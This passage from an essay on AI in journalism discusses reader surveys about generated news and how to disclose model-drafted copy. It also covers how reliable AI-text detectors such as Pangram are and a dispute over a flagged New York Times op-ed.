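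The study also cannot show that detail was the problem. The detailed notes contained phrases like "transparency and responsible innovation in journalism", which sound like a press office, and none of them named the sources or the person who had checked the article. A note that named both might have done better.

### How comfortable readers are

When surveys ask about generated news in the abstract, most people are not comfortable with a model writing all or most of a story. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of six countries, 12 percent of people were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, and 21 percent with news made mostly by AI with some human oversight. By comparison, 43 percent were comfortable with news made mostly by people with AI's help, and 62 percent with news made entirely by people. Russell and colleagues cite figures from the institute's larger *Digital News Report*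 of the same year, in which 19 percent were comfortable with generated news and 30 percent with news made by people and AI together.

In its 2024 survey of the same six countries, the institute asked how comfortable people were with news on different topics made mostly by AI with some human oversight. Subtracting the share who were uncomfortable from the share who were comfortable gave plus 7 points for fashion, plus 5 for sport and minus 33 for politics. In the experiment by Prajod and colleagues, notes did no harm to political articles, but groups of 16 and 18 are too small to detect a modest loss of trust. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a person can dislike the idea of generated political news and still rate a particular article as fair. An editor should probably give the survey more weight.

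In the 2025 survey, only a third of people thought that journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it, so a newspaper that checks all of its AI output has reason to tell readers that it does.

### Whether to label reviewed copy

The argument that newspapers have a duty to disclose doesn't depend on whether disclosure builds trust. In a Pew survey cited by Russell and colleagues, 76 percent of Americans called it highly important to be able to tell whether a model wrote what they are reading. A newspaper that keeps quiet because readers would think less of a model-drafted article is relying on their ignorance, which is hard to reconcile with the SPJ's principle of being accountable and transparent.

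The argument against labeling is that a true label can still mislead. If readers take "AI-generated" to mean that nobody checked the story, putting it on the library story gives them a false impression of Nair's work. The label also singles out one kind of shortcut, since nobody asks a reporter to disclose that she retyped a company's press release without adding a fact. A few of the readers Prajod and colleagues interviewed questioned whether notes were needed at all, especially when a model only helped with editing.

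Both arguments have force, but the second is really an objection to a two-word label. A newspaper can avoid the false impression by saying what happened, and the library story might carry this note:

> A language model drafted this story from our reporter's notes and a recording of the meeting. Priya Nair checked every statement against them. Sources: Tuesday's council meeting; council budget paper, page 4.

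The note is short, names the checker, and lists the sources, which is the only addition that an experiment has shown to help. It also has to be true. If Nair had twelve minutes for the story and checked a third of the claims, the note's second sentence would deceive readers more than publishing no note.

A sensible rule is to put a note on any article that contains sentences written by a model, even if the law doesn't require one. If the model only transcribed an interview or corrected spelling, a policy page is enough, because a note on every article would lead readers to skip notes. Six of the readers whom Prajod and colleagues interviewed expected people to skip detailed notes anyway, and some compared them with cookie notices.

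Readers in that study also suggested other designs, most often a short note with a button that opens the full explanation. Eight of the 11 people who preferred a one-line disclosure suggested something like it. Nobody in the experiment used such a note, so we don't know whether it avoids the loss of trust, but it is easy to try. A bar showing that an article is "30% AI" is a worse idea, because nobody can measure such a share sensibly and the 30 percent might include the article's one false accusation. A "No AI used" label suits a magazine like *Current Affairs*, provided that its contributors keep to the rule.

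Not disclosing that a model was used also carries a growing risk, because some readers now check. Ruberry (2026), in *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram*, describes people who run published writing through Pangram, an AI detector, and says it has helped expose AI use at the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Testing a 750-word article costs about 38 cents at Pangram's list price.

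Disclosure does not make a slanted political story safe to print, though. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed some 1,600 Americans a generated message about a public policy, and told some that an AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and others nothing. The messages shifted people's views by almost 10 points on average. Readers believed the labels, but the labels made no significant difference to how much the messages persuaded them.

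### What a detector can settle

The best detectors very rarely flag English text that is known to be human-written. Pangram's makers report a false-positive rate of 0.001 percent on news. Two outside economists, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, measured 0.08 percent on a broader range of text, close to the 0.1 percent that Russell and colleagues found in old opinion pieces. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works for Pangram, found that version 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human texts, though a sample of that size can't rule out a true rate of up to about 0.03 percent.

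What an editor wants to know is how likely a flag is to be right. Let *p* be the share of submitted essays that contain generated text, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of human essays that it flags by mistake. The chance that a flagged essay really contains generated text is

*p* × *s* ÷ (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

Suppose the false alarm rate *f* is 0.1 percent and the detection rate *s* is 97 percent. If 3.4 percent of essays contain generated text, roughly the share that Pangram flagged in national opinion pages in 2025, a flag is correct about 97 percent of the time. For veteran columnists, among whom the share is half a percent at most, a flag is correct at most about 83 percent of the time. The *Times* published about 3,800 opinion pieces a year during the period Russell and colleagues studied. At one false alarm per thousand, a reader who tested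 them all would wrongly accuse about four writers a year, and the public would hear only about the accusations.

Those rates come mostly from older texts, because nobody can be certain who wrote a newer one. People who read generated prose all day may start to write like it, which would cause more false alarms, though nobody has measured how many more.

A second detector gives only limited confirmation that a model was used. Russell and colleagues ran GPTZero, a rival product, on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labeled human and half AI-generated. GPTZero agreed on 98.4 percent of the human half but only 78.4 percent of the AI half. The researchers attribute the disagreement to the tools' different handling of mixed text. Newer language models agreed with Pangram on 93 to 98 percent of the 1,000 news articles from November 2026. But tools that learned from similar examples can make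 the same mistake, so agreement doesn't prove that a label is correct.

Detectors are least conclusive on text that mixes human and AI writing. One of the test collections that Desai and colleagues used counts any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, even when the model changed only about 2 percent of the words. Pangram applies the label "AI-assisted" only above a certain amount of editing. Both definitions are valid, but they give opposite answers about the same lightly edited essay.

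Many of the public disputes concern this middle ground, where the detector's result and the writer's account can both be accurate. Stanciuc's *A Berkeley professor wrote about students cutting corners* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Pangram flagged part of an op-ed on falling academic standards by a Berkeley mathematics professor, who said she had used AI only to edit. A month later, after Pangram flagged several of his pieces, Dartmouth's provost similarly said that AI made his writing more efficient but did not replace his judgement, according to The Dartmouth's *Op-eds, academic articles by Provost Santiago Schnell flagged as 'AI-written'* (2026).

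A detector's result can also depend on how much text it is given. The essayist Freddie deBoer describes an example in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* (2026). A reader accused him of using AI after Pangram rated a passage of about 300 words from one of his essays 100 percent AI-written. DeBoer, who says he never uses models to write or edit, entered the whole essay of about 5,000 words, and Pangram rated it 100 percent human, including the passage. When he split the passage into smaller pieces, Pangram rated those human too. One example doesn't give an error rate, but nobody should accuse a writer based on an excerpt chosen because it looked suspicious.

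European law may eventually make some of this easier. Companies that sign the code of practice agree to mark the text their models generate and to offer a way of detecting the marks. One method, *watermarking*, nudges a model's choice of words into a statistical pattern that a program can recognise. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* reports that Anthropic has set out how it will mark Claude's text (Uuk, 2026). Heavy rewriting can destroy such a pattern, and anyone can run an open-weight model without it. A mark would therefore be good evidence that a model produced the text, but a missing mark would not prove that a person wrote it.

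### The essay of 25 November

The dispute over Jonathan Alpert's *New York Times* essay shows how much evidence a detector can provide. Pangram scored the essay as more than 70 percent AI, but Alpert says he wrote it himself. Harrison Dupré got the same score as the readers who had tested the essay, then tested Alpert's other work. Pangram scored several of his 2026 articles as more than 90 percent AI and a few as 100 percent, including pieces for *Outkick* and the *Daily Wire*. It classified articles he had published in the 2010s, including one in the *Times*, as entirely human.

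The detector is very unlikely to have falsely flagged so many articles by chance, and the older pieces show that Alpert's style has not always triggered it. Alpert replied that his writing has changed since then and that many editors have helped to shape it. One newspaper's editing can't explain the pattern, since the articles appeared in several outlets. A change in his style could in principle, but only if he had begun to write more like a model. He also suspects that some of the criticism is politically motivated, which may be true but doesn't affect the detector's score.

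On balance, the evidence suggests that Alpert used a model in some way, but it doesn't show how, and he may be telling the truth. When Harrison Dupré asked whether he had used AI to generate or edit any of the published text, Alpert said he had written the article himself and occasionally accepts automatic spelling and grammar suggestions. Some writing software now offers to rephrase whole sentences, and a person might accept many such suggestions without thinking of it as using AI. The *Times* would not accept that distinction, because its rules for contributors since May 2026 forbid not only generated drafts but also having a model tidy or reword sentences that the writer composed herself.

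The paper did not respond to Harrison Dupré's request for comment, but it could probably learn more from its own files than from any detector. The editors who revised the essay with Alpert should have his first submission, and any flagged sentences already in it did not come from the editing. His notes and the document's version history would show whether the text was added sentence by sentence or in large blocks.

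Alpert asked whether writers must now document how they work in case someone accuses them of using AI. Contributors to a newspaper that bans AI probably do, but this need not be a burden, because most word processors can save a version history automatically. Russell and colleagues suggest that newspapers also collect a statement about AI use with every outside submission. An editor who has both records can answer an accusation with more evidence than a detector's percentage and the writer's denial.
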